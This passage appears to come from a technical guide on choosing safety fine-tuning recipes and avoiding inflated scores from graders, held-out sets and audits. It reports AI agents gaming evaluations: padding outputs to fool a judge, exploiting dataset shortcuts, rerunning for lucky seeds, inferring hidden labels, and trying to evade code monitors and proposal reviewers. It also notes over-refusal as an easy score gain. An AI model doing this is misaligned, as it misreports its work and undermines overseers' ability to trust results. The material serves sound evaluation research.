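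| Margin | One recipe tested | Five recipes tested | 150 recipes tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 500 | about 800 | about 1,440 |
| 2 points | about 3,100 | about 5,000 | about 9,000 |

Testing all 150 recipes strictly with a 5-point margin would take about 216,000 evaluations. Screening them with a lenient gate on 200 prompts each, then testing the best five strictly on 800 new prompts each, takes 34,000. The second test needs new prompts because some of the five may have passed the first by luck.

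Several gates also reject more good recipes than one does. If a harmless recipe has an 80% chance of passing each of three independent gates, it passes all three only 51% of the time. Raising the overall chance to 80% requires about a 93% chance at each gate. For a single recipe with a 5-point margin, that takes about 780 prompts per gate instead of 500.

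## When an AI agent runs the search

A developer chooses the graders and gates before a search begins, but an agent that reads earlier scores can learn what those graders and gates let through. In a sweep fixed in advance, a blind spot helps only the recipes that happen to trigger it. When an agent writes the recipes, a recipe that triggers a blind spot gets a high score, and the agent copies it in later recipes, even if it doesn't know that the grader is wrong.

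In Wahi's contract-review example, an optimizer repeatedly rewrote another agent's prompt, and a language-model judge checked whether that agent's explanations matched those of human reviewers. The judge gave too much weight to certain stock terms. Nobody had told the optimizer this, but it made every explanation open with a preamble full of those terms, which broke no rule. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent had become no better at finding faulty clauses. Wahi argues that optimizers favour the cases where judge and task disagree because the score is easiest to raise there.

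In safety work, refusing more is often the easiest way to raise a score, as the single-benchmark searches showed. In the larger searches by Chen and colleagues, 69 of the 73 rejected recipes for GLM-4-32B failed the over-refusal gate, as did 84 of the 90 for Qwen2.5-72B. A fixed sweep might also produce many models that refuse too much, so these counts don't isolate the effect of the agents' access to scores.

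The choice of methods is better evidence of adaptation. On two of the ten faults, the agents switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference training about halfway through, once preference training scored better. In a separate jailbreak experiment, Chen and colleagues sorted recipes into eight families of methods. Teams that started from five different human ideas tried more varied recipes at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 recipes. By the second half of the search, the entropy across families had fallen to about 0.4 bits, equivalent to 1.3 equally common families. If a blind spot made the dominant family look good, most later recipes would share the error, and comparing them with one another wouldn't reveal it.

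### A3, an agent for safety fine-tuning

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presents the Automated Alignment Agent (A3), which fixes a safety fault starting from a single example of it. Anthropic released the system in March 2026. One part generates data, another fine-tunes the model, and the two share a log of earlier experiments.

The data-generation agent writes a hypothesis about what kind of query triggers the fault, then proposes variations that each change at most two things. For each hypothesis, the system generates 20 queries meant to trigger the fault and 20 harmless counterparts. Before proposing the next hypothesis, the agent receives example queries, failure rates and false refusal rates for every earlier one. Ten rounds produce roughly 55 hypotheses, or about 1,100 queries of each kind.

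A3 then divides the data into training (70%), validation (20%) and test (10%) sets. The training and validation queries come from the same hypotheses, and the test queries come from hypotheses that an agent selects because they are unlike the rest.

The fine-tuning agent runs 30 rounds of supervised fine-tuning. In each round, it reads all earlier results and chooses the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, the weight on each hypothesis and the share of ordinary training data. Claude Sonnet 4 grades the responses and is told in its prompt whether the query was unsafe and what response to expect, which leaves less room for misjudgment. The goal is a failure rate below 5% and a capability loss of at most 1%, with as few false refusals as possible.

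On sycophancy, A3 brought Qwen-2.5-7B's failure rate on the test set to 5.3%, with 1.1% false refusals. It also reduced sycophancy from 68.0% to 42.0% on one benchmark from outside the system and raised the score on another, a test of political neutrality, from 45.7% to 70.4%.

The external benchmarks are stronger evidence because A3 wrote its own test queries and recorded in the shared log which hypotheses they came from. The 5.3% and 42.0% come from tests of different difficulty, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much the lower figure overstates the improvement. But a developer who saw only the 5.3% would think the fault was almost gone.

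In the sycophancy experiment, accuracy on MMLU-Pro went from 52.9% to 52.4%. Each figure has a margin of error of 2.5 points, so the test can't show whether the loss in capability stayed within the goal of 1%.

Adapting to earlier results also has benefits. A fixed data mixture, used with the settings that worked for Qwen, cut Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 46% to 12%. A3 avoided this by devoting 85% of the training mixture to ordinary data, but sycophancy then fell by only a little over 2 points.

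### The weak-to-strong study

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes agents that searched for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. Methods scored 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. Two of the researchers had earlier spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23.

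The agents could submit predictions to a remote scorer as often as they liked, and some gamed the score. They exploited patterns in the datasets that revealed the answers, kept whichever random seed scored best, and used the returned scores to infer hidden labels. None of the researchers had predicted these exploits, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries.

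Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions effectively turned their test set into a validation set. The 0.97 score was therefore selected using the test set, so results on other tasks are better evidence of how well the methods work. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which is still about twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made results on code worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

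The out-of-distribution tests did not expose the dataset shortcuts. On maths and code, methods that exploited the shortcuts also did well on these tests, presumably because the test sets contained the same patterns.

### The integrity audit

Chen and colleagues checked their agents for cheating after each search. A monitoring model read every agent's record in chunks, including its written reasoning, and rated how suspicious each chunk was on a scale of 1 to 5. One rating of 4 or more was enough to flag the record, whether or not the attempt to cheat had worked. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each flagged record in full to confirm the finding.

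The audit found cheating in 39 of 1,601 recipes, or 2.4%, which would be three or four in a typical search of 150. In 26 cases, the agent reran the same model to get a luckier score; one agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model" in its reasoning. In ten, the agent used training data that copied a benchmark's format and tried to evade the code monitor. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the model that reviewed proposals. Some recipes fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a rerun of a recipe that already worked well. The study did not report any of the 39 as its best.

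These figures count only the attempts the monitor detected. Chen and colleagues say the agents were "not strongly trying to evade detection", and that a more reward-seeking agent might tamper with the scoring or overfit the held-out data. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not. The final reviewer was the same model as the agents, so it may have missed behavior that a different model would have flagged.

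A low rate of cheating doesn't mean the scores are accurate. The monitor also checked for surface tricks that raise a score without a real improvement, but it could detect only those that left some sign in the record. An agent that builds on whatever scored well can exploit a blind spot without describing it.

### What the agent sees

Chen and colleagues hid the scored test items from the agents but named the benchmarks. The benchmarks are public and the agents could search the web, so keeping test data out of training also depended on the monitor that read each recipe's code. The drawback of hiding the items is that an agent can't read the responses that failed, so it has to guess why a score is low.

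PROCTOR, Wahi's system for optimizing prompts, is a compromise. The agents that diagnose failures and draft changes see failed training cases but no held-out ones, and the system takes only the overall pass rate from the held-out set. That rate is imprecise when the set is small. In the largest suite, it rose by 10.5 points, which is two cases out of 19.

A developer can also give the agent one combined score instead of a score for each benchmark. For the earlier recipe that closes 70%, 70% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks, five more points on the third would add about 8 points to the geometric mean, while five more on the first would add less than 1. With separate scores, the agent can see where to concentrate, whether the quickest gain there comes from a real fix or from exploiting a grader's error. With only the combined score, it would need extra submissions to learn where to concentrate.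 But this would also slow honest work, and neither Chen and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues tested the trade-off. The developer should still keep the separate scores to check whether one benchmark accounts for most of a gain.

Limiting submissions reduces both what the agent learns about the grader and its chances of a lucky score. Wen and colleagues found that a limit suppressed gaming only when it was very low, about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and still gamed the score. Such a low limit also lowers the selected recipe's true quality. In the earlier 200-prompt example, cutting the sweep from 150 recipes to ten reduces inflation but lowers the winner's expected true quality from 72.8% to 71.6%.

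A simpler remedy for reruns is to have the leaderboard show the average of all runs of a recipe instead of the best one. Rerunning a recipe then makes its score more accurate and no longer favours recipes that had a lucky run. The developer would have to count trivially edited versions as the same recipe, or an agent could get around the rule by changing a setting that doesn't matter.

### What the agent submits

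In the weak-to-strong study, the agents submitted predictions and so controlled every answer that was scored. Chen and colleagues' agents instead submitted a trained model, and a separate evaluator ran it on the hidden prompts, which makes it much harder to infer individual test answers from the scores. The held-out data belonged to a separate user account, and the agents' processes had no permission to read it. This setup takes more computing and engineering. It protects the scoring process but does not make the grader more accurate.

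A developer can also restrict which parts of a recipe the agent may change. In another experiment, to keep each attempt cheap and fast, Chen and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 but not change the training method. In about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% is the highest of many scores on the audit that the agent was optimizing, so the true difference between the best solution and the released model is probably larger. A narrower search is also easier to inspect, but it rules out methods that might work better.

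In the main searches, each agent wrote a description of its recipe's data, objective and settings before training. The system locked this text and later posted it beside the score, so the agent couldn't invent a rationale afterwards. Besides the monitor that enforced the rules, a second model checked that the code matched the description. The evaluator scored only approved code, and any edit required new approval.

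Freezing the description doesn't correct for the number of attempts, because the winner is still selected from 150 recipes, however carefully they are documented. It also adds reading, and recipes became more complex over the course of every search, although complexity had little relation to score among recipes from the same stage. A developer can limit the work by having a person read only the leading recipes and their code.

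### Checks that can overrule a judge

Both reviewers in that system were language models, which an agent can mislead. PROCTOR rejects any change that fails a set of fixed checks, even if its language-model reviewer would approve it. The checks limit the number of edits and added examples, search for forbidden instructions to use tools, and confirm that the prompt still works and produces the required format. A change that passes still needs the reviewer's approval, and the system reverses it if the pass rate on the training cases then falls.

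Wahi reports 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 rounds, but the fixed rules were responsible for only some of them. Six changes passed the rules and the reviewer but then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Three contained forbidden instructions. Two added too many examples, although the optimizer's instructions had allowed that many. Another was the broken rubric described earlier. Wahi says elsewhere that only a human audit caught it.

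The remaining case involved a test item that no agent could pass honestly because its reference answer was wrong. In early runs, agents had found stored answers and scored 100% on a set of 47 cases that included this item. Without access to the answers, the score was 68.1%. Wahi now plants impossible items deliberately, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. This takes little effort, but it detects only leaked answers, not a judge's errors. An agent could also evade it by failing the planted item on purpose.

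Fixed rules also catch only the problems their writers anticipated. The preamble of stock terms broke none of them, and checking the pass rate couldn't reveal the problem because the same judge produced that rate. Feedback from the checks adds another risk, which is that a revised change may satisfy the reviewer without being any better than the rejected version. PROCTOR allows up to three attempts at a rejected change, and the optimizer remembers the reviewer's objections.

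Wahi's preprint covers one system built on one family of models, and most of its test sets have fewer than 20 cases, so it gives little basis for estimating how often such rules would help in a fine-tuning sweep. The rules are still worth including because they need so little compute. In the one run with full usage figures, proposing and reviewing changes took about 15,000 tokens and running the tests took about 45 million, while the fixed rules needed almost no compute.

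## Held-out graders and the cost of reusing them

The checks described so far are all part of the search, so their results influence which recipe wins. A held-out grader's scores play no part in the search, so a recipe can't have won by exploiting that grader's particular mistakes. This protection lasts only until someone acts on the scores.

Graders can do three jobs in a sweep. A *guiding grader* scores recipes during the search and influences which ones come next. A *choosing grader* scores a few finalists after the search, and the developer keeps the best. A *measuring grader* scores only the chosen recipe and the starting model.

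Only the measuring grader's score is free of selection effects. Suppose three finalists differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the choosing grader tests each on 200 prompts, with a chance error of 3.2 points. Under the earlier inflation formula, the choosing grader's score for the chosen recipe is about 2.6 points too high on average, even though the search never used that grader.

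### New prompts and new graders

Scoring the winner on new prompts with the same grader that guided selection removes the effect of lucky prompts, but the grader's blind spots remain. The table applies this to the earlier sweep of 150 recipes, each tested on 2,000 prompts, where true quality and blind-spot error both had a standard deviation of 2 points. The new graders have blind-spot error of the same size.

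| How the developer scores the winner | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Guiding grader, original prompts | 78.0% |
| Guiding grader, new prompts | 77.0% |
| New grader with unrelated errors, original responses | 74.4% |
| New grader whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the old one's, new prompts | 75.6% |
| New grader with unrelated errors, new prompts | 73.5% |

The winner's true quality is 73.5%. Using new prompts alone removes 1 of the 4.5 points of inflation. A new grader with unrelated errors removes most of the inflation even on the original responses, but one that shares many of the old grader's errors leaves about 2 points. Afrin and Shihab's proof about common errors implies that the scores alone aren't enough to determine how much two graders' errors overlap.

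These figures are averages over many sweeps. The new grader has its own blind spots, which typically shift its score for a single recipe by 2 points in either direction. These errors don't systematically favour the winner, as the original grader's did, but they don't average out in a single measurement.

### How a held-out set loses value

A developer can unintentionally turn a grader meant to measure recipes into one that helps choose them. Suppose a recipe must score at least 73% on a held-out set of 200 prompts, and the developer changes the search and tries again whenever the winning recipe falls short. If each winning recipe's true rate is only 70%, it has about a 20% chance of passing by luck. If the errors are independent, the developer has about a 67% chance of getting a passing result to report within five attempts.

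The damage depends on how many different recipes the held-out results could lead the developer to choose. Five pass-or-fail results can form at most 32 patterns, so they can lead to at most 32 final recipes. Exact scores can form far more patterns and guide the search much more closely. The two procedures below limit how much information about the held-out set reaches the search.

### The reusable holdout

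Cynthia Dwork and colleagues describe a procedure called Thresholdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). It needs two sets of data, which in a sweep would be the selection set and a held-out set drawn at random from the same pool of prompts. The developer fixes a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Add random noise to T.
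2. For each recipe, compute the average score on both sets and the gap between them.
3. Compare the gap with the noisy threshold, adding fresh noise to the comparison.
4. If the gap is below the threshold, return the selection-set score.
5. If it is above the threshold, return the held-out score with some noise added, reduce the budget by one, and draw new noise for the threshold.
6. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

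The noise comes from Laplace distributions, with scales of 2σ for the threshold, 4σ for the comparison and σ for the returned score. When the two sets agree, the answer reveals almost nothing about the held-out set, so the budget shrinks only when a recipe appears to have overfitted the selection set.

The guarantee comes from *differential privacy*, which limits how much any single item can affect the output. With n held-out prompts, replacing one changes the probability of any sequence of answers by a factor of at most exp(2B/(σn)). A recipe that depends so little on each held-out prompt has an expected pass rate on those prompts of at most exp(2B/(σn)) times its expected pass rate on new ones.

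For example, with a budget of 10, a noise level of 1 point (σ = 0.01) and 2,000 held-out prompts, the factor is e, or about 2.7, which rules out almost nothing. With 40,000 prompts it is about 1.05, so a recipe with a true pass rate of 75% could have an expected held-out score of at most about 79%. A sharper analysis in the paper requires fewer prompts when the budget is large. The required number of prompts grows only logarithmically with the total number of questions, but much faster with the number of questions that use up the budget.

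An agent-run sweep may use up the budget quickly because later recipes build on those that scored well on the selection set. Thresholdout also doesn't correct for the grader's blind spots. If the same grader scores both sets, a recipe that exploits the grader's mistakes scores high on both, the gap is small, and Thresholdout returns the inflated score. Using a different benchmark as the held-out set would not solve this, because the two averages would usually differ and every recipe would use up some of the budget.

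### The Ladder

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed a simpler procedure for machine-learning competitions in *The Ladder* (2015). It limits what a public leaderboard reveals about the data behind it, and needs no noise. For a score where higher is better, the steps are:

1. Choose a step size, such as 5 points, and post a starting score.
2. Score each submission privately on the held-out set.
3. If the score beats the posted one by more than the step size, round it to the nearest multiple of the step and post it.
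4. Otherwise leave the posted score unchanged.

Blum and Hardt prove that the posted score stays close to the best true score among the submissions so far, even if competitors adapt each submission to earlier results. With a suitable step size and n held-out items, the error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3), ignoring a logarithmic factor. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many items, compared with four times for a single recipe fixed in advance.

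This is because the leaderboard has few possible histories. Suppose the posted score starts at 60%, the step is 5 points and agents submit 150 recipes. The score can then rise at most eight times. If each history of posted scores determines the next recipe, at most about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ different recipes could ever be submitted. With 2,000 prompts, σ is at most 1.1 points, so the earlier bound of σ√(2 ln N) limits the expected largest chance error among these recipes to about 9 points.

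If the leaderboard instead posted the exact score of every submission, the same calculation would give a limit of more than 50 points, which is too loose to guarantee anything. For 150 recipes fixed in advance, the limit is 3.5 points. All three limits are worst cases, and actual inflation will usually be much smaller, but comparing them shows how much of the risk comes from detailed feedback.

The Ladder also makes resubmitting an unchanged recipe less worthwhile, because a lucky run has to beat the posted score by a full step. But honest agents can't see small improvements either. Like Thresholdout, the Ladder protects against chance but not against the grader's consistent mistakes.

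### Choosing and measuring with SIREN

Both procedures above let a search keep using held-out data. SIREN, the split-and-weight method from Zhang and colleagues, starts after the search has finished. In the main experiments, the search used 100 questions and produced a shortlist of six or ten prompts or programs. SIREN then averaged its results over ten random splits of more than 1,000 other questions. Each candidate's weight was proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ controls how strongly the weights favour the top scorer.

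To get a confidence interval, SIREN estimates how much each question affects the result, both through the weights and through the measured scores. It then multiplies these effects by random numbers and adds them up, repeats this 2,000 times, and uses the spread of the totals. This accounts for uncertainty in both the choice and the measurement without rerunning the search.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on 176 combinations of model, subject, search method and search budget. The reference value was the quality of SIREN's weighted mixture of candidates. Depending on the subject and search method, the top candidate's own score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above this reference, while SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points in either direction. But with τ = 1, the mixture gives substantial weight to weaker candidates, so the top candidate should score above the reference even without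 luck.

In a fairer comparison, they measured each method's error against its own target on fresh data. The average error was 0.22 points for the top candidate's own score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both were right about whether tuning had helped in 165 of the 176 cases. With at most ten candidates and more than 1,000 questions, luck inflated the top candidate's score very little, so there was little to correct. The experiments therefore don't show that SIREN gives a more accurate score for a single chosen recipe.

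The confidence intervals are a better reason to use SIREN. In simulations with nearly tied candidates, intervals for a rule that always picks the top scorer contained the right value as little as 89.8% of the time. With SIREN's smooth weights, they contained it 93.7% to 96.0% of the time, close to the intended 95%. A developer can shift the mixture toward the top recipe by lowering τ. At τ = 0.05, candidates that score 0.80 and 0.70 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12, compared with 0.52 and 0.48 at τ = 1.

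### Held-out benchmarks in the agent study

Chen and colleagues used different graders at each stage of their main searches. They guided each search with three to five public benchmarks, then used a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw to choose among the top three recipes on the leaderboard. Finally, they measured the chosen recipe with Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one language model tests another in conversation.

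Each held-out benchmark had to test the same kind of fault as the guiding benchmarks, using different material. The held-out deception benchmark, for example, tested whether a model lies under pressure rather than whether it obeys an instruction to lie. The graders' independence varied by fault. For jailbreaks, the held-out benchmark used a new family of attacks and a different, rubric-based grader. For power seeking and privacy, the held-out data came from unused parts of a benchmark that had also guided the search, so the two probably shared blind spots.

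The top recipe on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten held-out benchmarks. This is the study's best evidence that the searches found real improvements, because Chen and colleagues didn't use the held-out scores to pick these recipes. If the recipes had no effect and the results were independent, all ten would come out ahead about one time in 1,000. The result is better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size, and it doesn't extend to faults with a different cause.

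Chen and colleagues also reran the recipes chosen by held-out score on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains on the held-out benchmarks persisted. Retraining removes any benefit from a lucky training seed, but not all the benefit from a lucky choice of prompts, because the same benchmarks had helped choose the recipes.

### Petri as the final measure

For each fault, Petri's auditor model follows a written brief to invent a new scenario and hold a conversation of one, three or five turns with the target model. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The chosen recipes did better than the untrained models for almost every fault and conversation length.

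In three-turn conversations, the average audit rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1 for prompt injection but only from 7.5 to 5.7 for deception. The drop for deception is about 28% of the way to a perfect score of 1, whereas the deception search's best recipe had closed 82% of the gap on the guiding benchmarks. A recipe can therefore improve greatly on the guiding benchmarks and still leave much of the fault in place. The difference between the two percentages isn't an estimate of how much the benchmark gains were inflated, because the scales differ and the audit is demanding, rating each conversation by its worst moment.

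Petri also changed the ranking of recipes in a smaller experiment. Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy and power-seeking searches but required each proposal to pass a novelty judge. The sycophancy search found a recipe that beat the original winner on the guiding benchmarks but did worse under Petri, where it was barely better than no training. On power seeking, the new and old winners scored similarly on the guiding benchmarks, but the new one was much safer under Petri. Each comparison rests on one search with the novelty requirement, but the guiding score did not predict the audit result in either case.

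Petri was only partly independent of the search. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both Petri's auditor and its judge. The rules prevented agents from training on text that Claude had written, which limited one source of shared errors. But the agents still decided what a safe answer should look like when they wrote templates and filters, and a judge from the same model family might share their mistakes. The auditor could also miss the same kinds of scenario that the agents overlooked.

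Adding a judge from another developer would be useful, but it wouldn't guarantee independent errors. Kohli found that Claude and Gemini, which come from different developers, made the most correlated errors in a panel of nine models.

### When Petri guided the search

Petri became the grader used to guide the larger searches. Scoring ten behaviours with public benchmarks would have taken 30 to 50 evaluations per trained model, while a single audit of 548 conversations covered all ten. Twelve agents worked on each model for seven days.

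| Model | Trained models scored | Average rating before training | Average rating at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | 340 | 6.20 | 4.92 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 227 | 6.54 | 4.30 |

Luck in the audit conversations can't explain improvements this large. Ratings from 1 to 10 have a standard deviation of at most 4.5, so an average over 548 independent conversations has a standard error of at most about 0.19. Picking the best of 340 equally good models would then lower the rating by at most about 0.6 on average, but the observed falls were 1.3 and 2.2. However, consistent errors by Petri's judge could account for any part of the improvement.

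The improvement was also uneven. The winning GLM recipe closed 54% of the gap for sexual content but only 9% for harmful uplift (help with causing harm).

Chen and colleagues added gates against four ways of gaining a better rating without becoming safer, and kept the capability tests from the main searches.

| Gate | How it was measured |
|---|---|
| Incoherent output | A rule that counts very short or repetitive responses |
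| Lost capability | Tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, scored by rules |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Judge's rating of the audit conversations |
| Awareness of being tested | Judge's rating of the audit conversations |
| Decline in any of the ten behaviours | Judge's rating of the audit conversations |

Only the coherence rule and the capability tests were independent of the judge, and neither measures safety. The awareness gate looks for signs of test awareness in what the model writes, so a model that recognised a test without mentioning it would pass. All five gates also helped select the winning recipe. Chen and colleagues report no held-out safety benchmark or second judge for these winners, so no grader was left to measure them independently of the search. The public benchmarks from the main study could have served this purpose once Petri was guiding the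 search.

The search on the early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 has the same limitation. The 65% result, compared with 72% for the released model, comes from the same Petri audit that guided the agent, and the study reports no separate test of the winning solution. The checkpoint had already received some safety-relevant training, and the winning solution added only about 2,400 examples. Chen and colleagues also note that the comparison covers only the ten faults and is limited evidence about alignment in general.

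### Anchoring a judge with human labels

When every available model might share the guiding grader's mistakes, a small sample of human labels provides an outside check. The developer lets the judge grade a large set of new responses from the chosen recipe, picks some of them at random, and has people label those without seeing the judge's verdict. The corrected estimate is

judge's average on all responses + (people's average − judge's average on the labelled responses).

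Suppose the judge rates 90% of 5,000 responses safe. On 200 labelled responses, it rates 91% safe and people rate 84% safe. The correction is −7 points, which lowers the estimate from 90% to 83%. If the judge and the people disagree on 11% of the labelled responses, the standard error is about 2.3 points. The 200 human labels alone would give a standard error of 2.6 points, so the judge adds little precision here. The labels, however, remove a 7-point bias from the judge's score.

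This method is a basic form of *prediction-powered inference*. A refined version weights the judge's verdicts less when they are less informative. If r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, and judge verdicts are unlimited, the best weighting reduces the number of human labels needed by a factor of 1/(1 − r²). To halve that number, r must be about 0.71.

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if a judge is no more accurate at grading than the evaluated model is at the task, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. For a safety test, this limit applies when the judge's error rate is at least as high as the model's rate of unsafe responses.

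The next table works out how many human labels 200 are worth when combined with an unlimited number of judge verdicts.

| True safe rate | Judge's errors | 200 human labels are worth about |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% of responses, half of them missed harm and half false alarms | 890 |
| 90% | 10% of responses, all of them false alarms | 360 |
| 90% | 10% of responses, half of them missed harm and half false alarms | 250 |
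| 98% | 5% of responses, all of them false alarms | 270 |

The judge saves the most human labelling when a model fails often, and much less when the model is nearly safe, because most of the judge's unsafe verdicts may then be false alarms. In the last three rows, the judge's error rate is at least as high as the model's failure rate, so combining the judge with a set of human labels is less useful than doubling the number of labels. A developer measuring the winner of a successful sweep will often be in this position and should plan for more human labels.

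The correction applies only to the recipe whose responses people labelled, because the judge may err more or less often on another recipe's responses. To measure a gain, the developer needs labels for both the winning model and the starting model. Hu and Tang's 64-item audit also scored only the starting and final versions on unused items, which accounts for luck. Human labels would also account for the judge's consistent errors. If the developer uses the labels to choose between recipes, the final measurement needs new labels on new responses.

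## Choosing a recipe, stopping the search and reporting the gain

A measuring grader gives a fair score to whichever recipe the developer picks, but the developer still has to decide which recipe to pick and when to stop searching. Both decisions depend on whether recipes that rank higher on the leaderboard still produce safer models.

### What a higher rank was worth under audit

For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues audited recipes from four levels of the leaderboard, as well as the untrained model. They considered only recipes that had passed the capability gate and improved every guiding benchmark. They ran 100 three-turn Petri audits on each, in which lower ratings mean safer behavior.

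| Place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top (the winner) | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement came in the lower half of the ranking. On prompt injection, the winner improved by 6.6 points and the middle recipe by 6.2. On deception, the winner was rated slightly worse than the middle recipe, but each rating has a margin of error of more than 0.6 points, so the winner could be anywhere from about 0.7 points safer to 1.1 points less safe. The bottom deception recipe was worse than no training, although it had slightly raised scores on every guiding benchmark.

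Chen and colleagues leave open whether returns stop or only slow down, because four recipes on each of two faults are too few to tell. They offer three explanations. The guiding benchmarks may provide no more useful information once a recipe satisfies them. Small models trained for 30 minutes may already be about as safe as they can get. Or safety may rise with the logarithm of the search score, so it would look flat near the top while still increasing.

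Luck could also contribute to the pattern in the table. A pool with some bad recipes and many good ones of similar quality would produce that pattern, because rank would reflect real differences in the lower half and mostly luck in the upper half. If quality and noise were both normally distributed, luck would instead flatten the whole line evenly, because the same share of any lead would reflect real quality at every rank.

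A developer can repeat this check on any sweep by auditing four or five recipes from across the leaderboard. If the middle recipe does as well in the audit as the top one, raising scores further on the same benchmarks is unlikely to help much.

### When to stop

The main searches ended after 48 hours or when the search score stopped rising. A flat score is poor evidence of whether more searching would help. In the search on Qwen2.5-72B, the winner appeared 80 hours before the end, and none of the next 112 recipes beat it. But if all 227 recipes had been independent draws from one pool, the best would have been among the first 115 about half the time. A rising score is no better, because luck and blind spots also raise it.

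*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) uses the term *overtuning* for searches that optimize a noisy validation score so hard that they choose a configuration that does worse on unseen data. To detect this, the developer needs a second score for each successive leader:

1. Before the search, set aside a grader and a set of prompts for these checks.
2. At regular intervals, such as every 25 recipes, score the current leader on them if it has changed.
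3. Compare the change in this held-out score with the change in the search score.
4. Stop when the search score has risen at two checks in a row and the held-out score has not.

One check in which the new leader scores lower on held-out prompts isn't enough reason to stop the search. Suppose the check uses 1,000 prompts and successive leaders get different results on 25% of them. The standard error of the difference is then 1.6 points, so a new leader that is truly 1 point better will still score lower about 26% of the time. Two such failures in a row would happen less than 7% of the time.

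These checks influence when the search ends, and therefore which recipe wins, so their prompts can't also supply the final measurement.

A fixed budget is simpler and often nearly as good. On average across the ten main searches, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the run. In the 200-prompt example, doubling the sweep from 150 recipes to 300 would raise the winning score by about 0.9 points but the winner's true quality by only about 0.2. The developer would gain more by using the extra 30,000 evaluations on the leading recipes.

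### Dropping weak recipes early

Testing every recipe equally wastes effort on recipes that are clearly poor. *Successive halving* moves that effort to the contenders. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, applied it to the choice of training settings. It works as follows:

1. Divide the total budget equally among the rounds. With n recipes, log₂ n rounds are enough, rounded up.
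2. In each round, divide that round's budget equally among the surviving recipes.
3. Rank the survivors and discard the worse half.
4. Repeat until one recipe remains.

With 16 recipes and 6,400 evaluations, each of the four rounds gets 1,600.

| Round | Recipes | New prompts per recipe | Total prompts per recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 8 | 200 | 300 |
| 3 | 4 | 400 | 700 |
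| 4 | 2 | 800 | 1,500 |

An equal split would give every recipe 400 prompts. Here the last two recipes get 1,500 each, which cuts the standard error of a score near 70% from 2.3 points to 1.2. The later rounds are also the time to add training seeds, by retraining the remaining recipes with different seeds and dividing the new prompts among the resulting models.

Jamieson and Talwalkar used the procedure to allocate training time, so it dropped weak settings partway through training. It typically reached test accuracy comparable to that of their baselines about ten times faster. However, it can drop a recipe that looks weak at first only because it learns slowly. When a training run takes only half an hour, a developer can avoid this by training every recipe fully and using successive halving only to allocate the tests.

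*Hyperband* (2016), which uses successive halving as a subroutine, gives a guarantee for settings drawn at random. With 150 draws and a large enough budget, there is a 95% chance that the chosen setting is better than, or only slightly worse than, the cutoff for the best 2.5% of the pool. The guarantee applies to the value the measured score eventually settles on. If the grader has a blind spot, that value is wrong, and successive halving will find the recipe that best exploits the blind spot. Using a different grader in the later rounds reduces this danger.

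For a large sweep, two rounds of testing may be enough. Suppose the developer tests all 150 recipes on 100 prompts each, then tests the best 15 on 1,000 new prompts each and ranks those 15 by their new scores. This takes 30,000 evaluations, the same as testing every recipe once on 200 prompts. If the scores follow the earlier normal model, the winner's expected true quality is about 74.0% with two rounds, compared with 72.8% with one.

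*Racing* replaces the fixed schedule with a statistical test. After each batch of prompts, the developer compares every surviving recipe with the current leader and drops those that are significantly worse. This removes obvious failures after one batch and keeps testing close contenders for as long as necessary. But each batch adds a chance of dropping the best recipe by mistake. With ten batches, a significance level of 0.5% per test keeps that risk to about 5% for a comparison with a fixed rival. The risk is higher if the current leader is ahead because of lucky results on earlier prompts, so each test should rely mainly on new ones.

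### Choosing among recipes that are nearly tied

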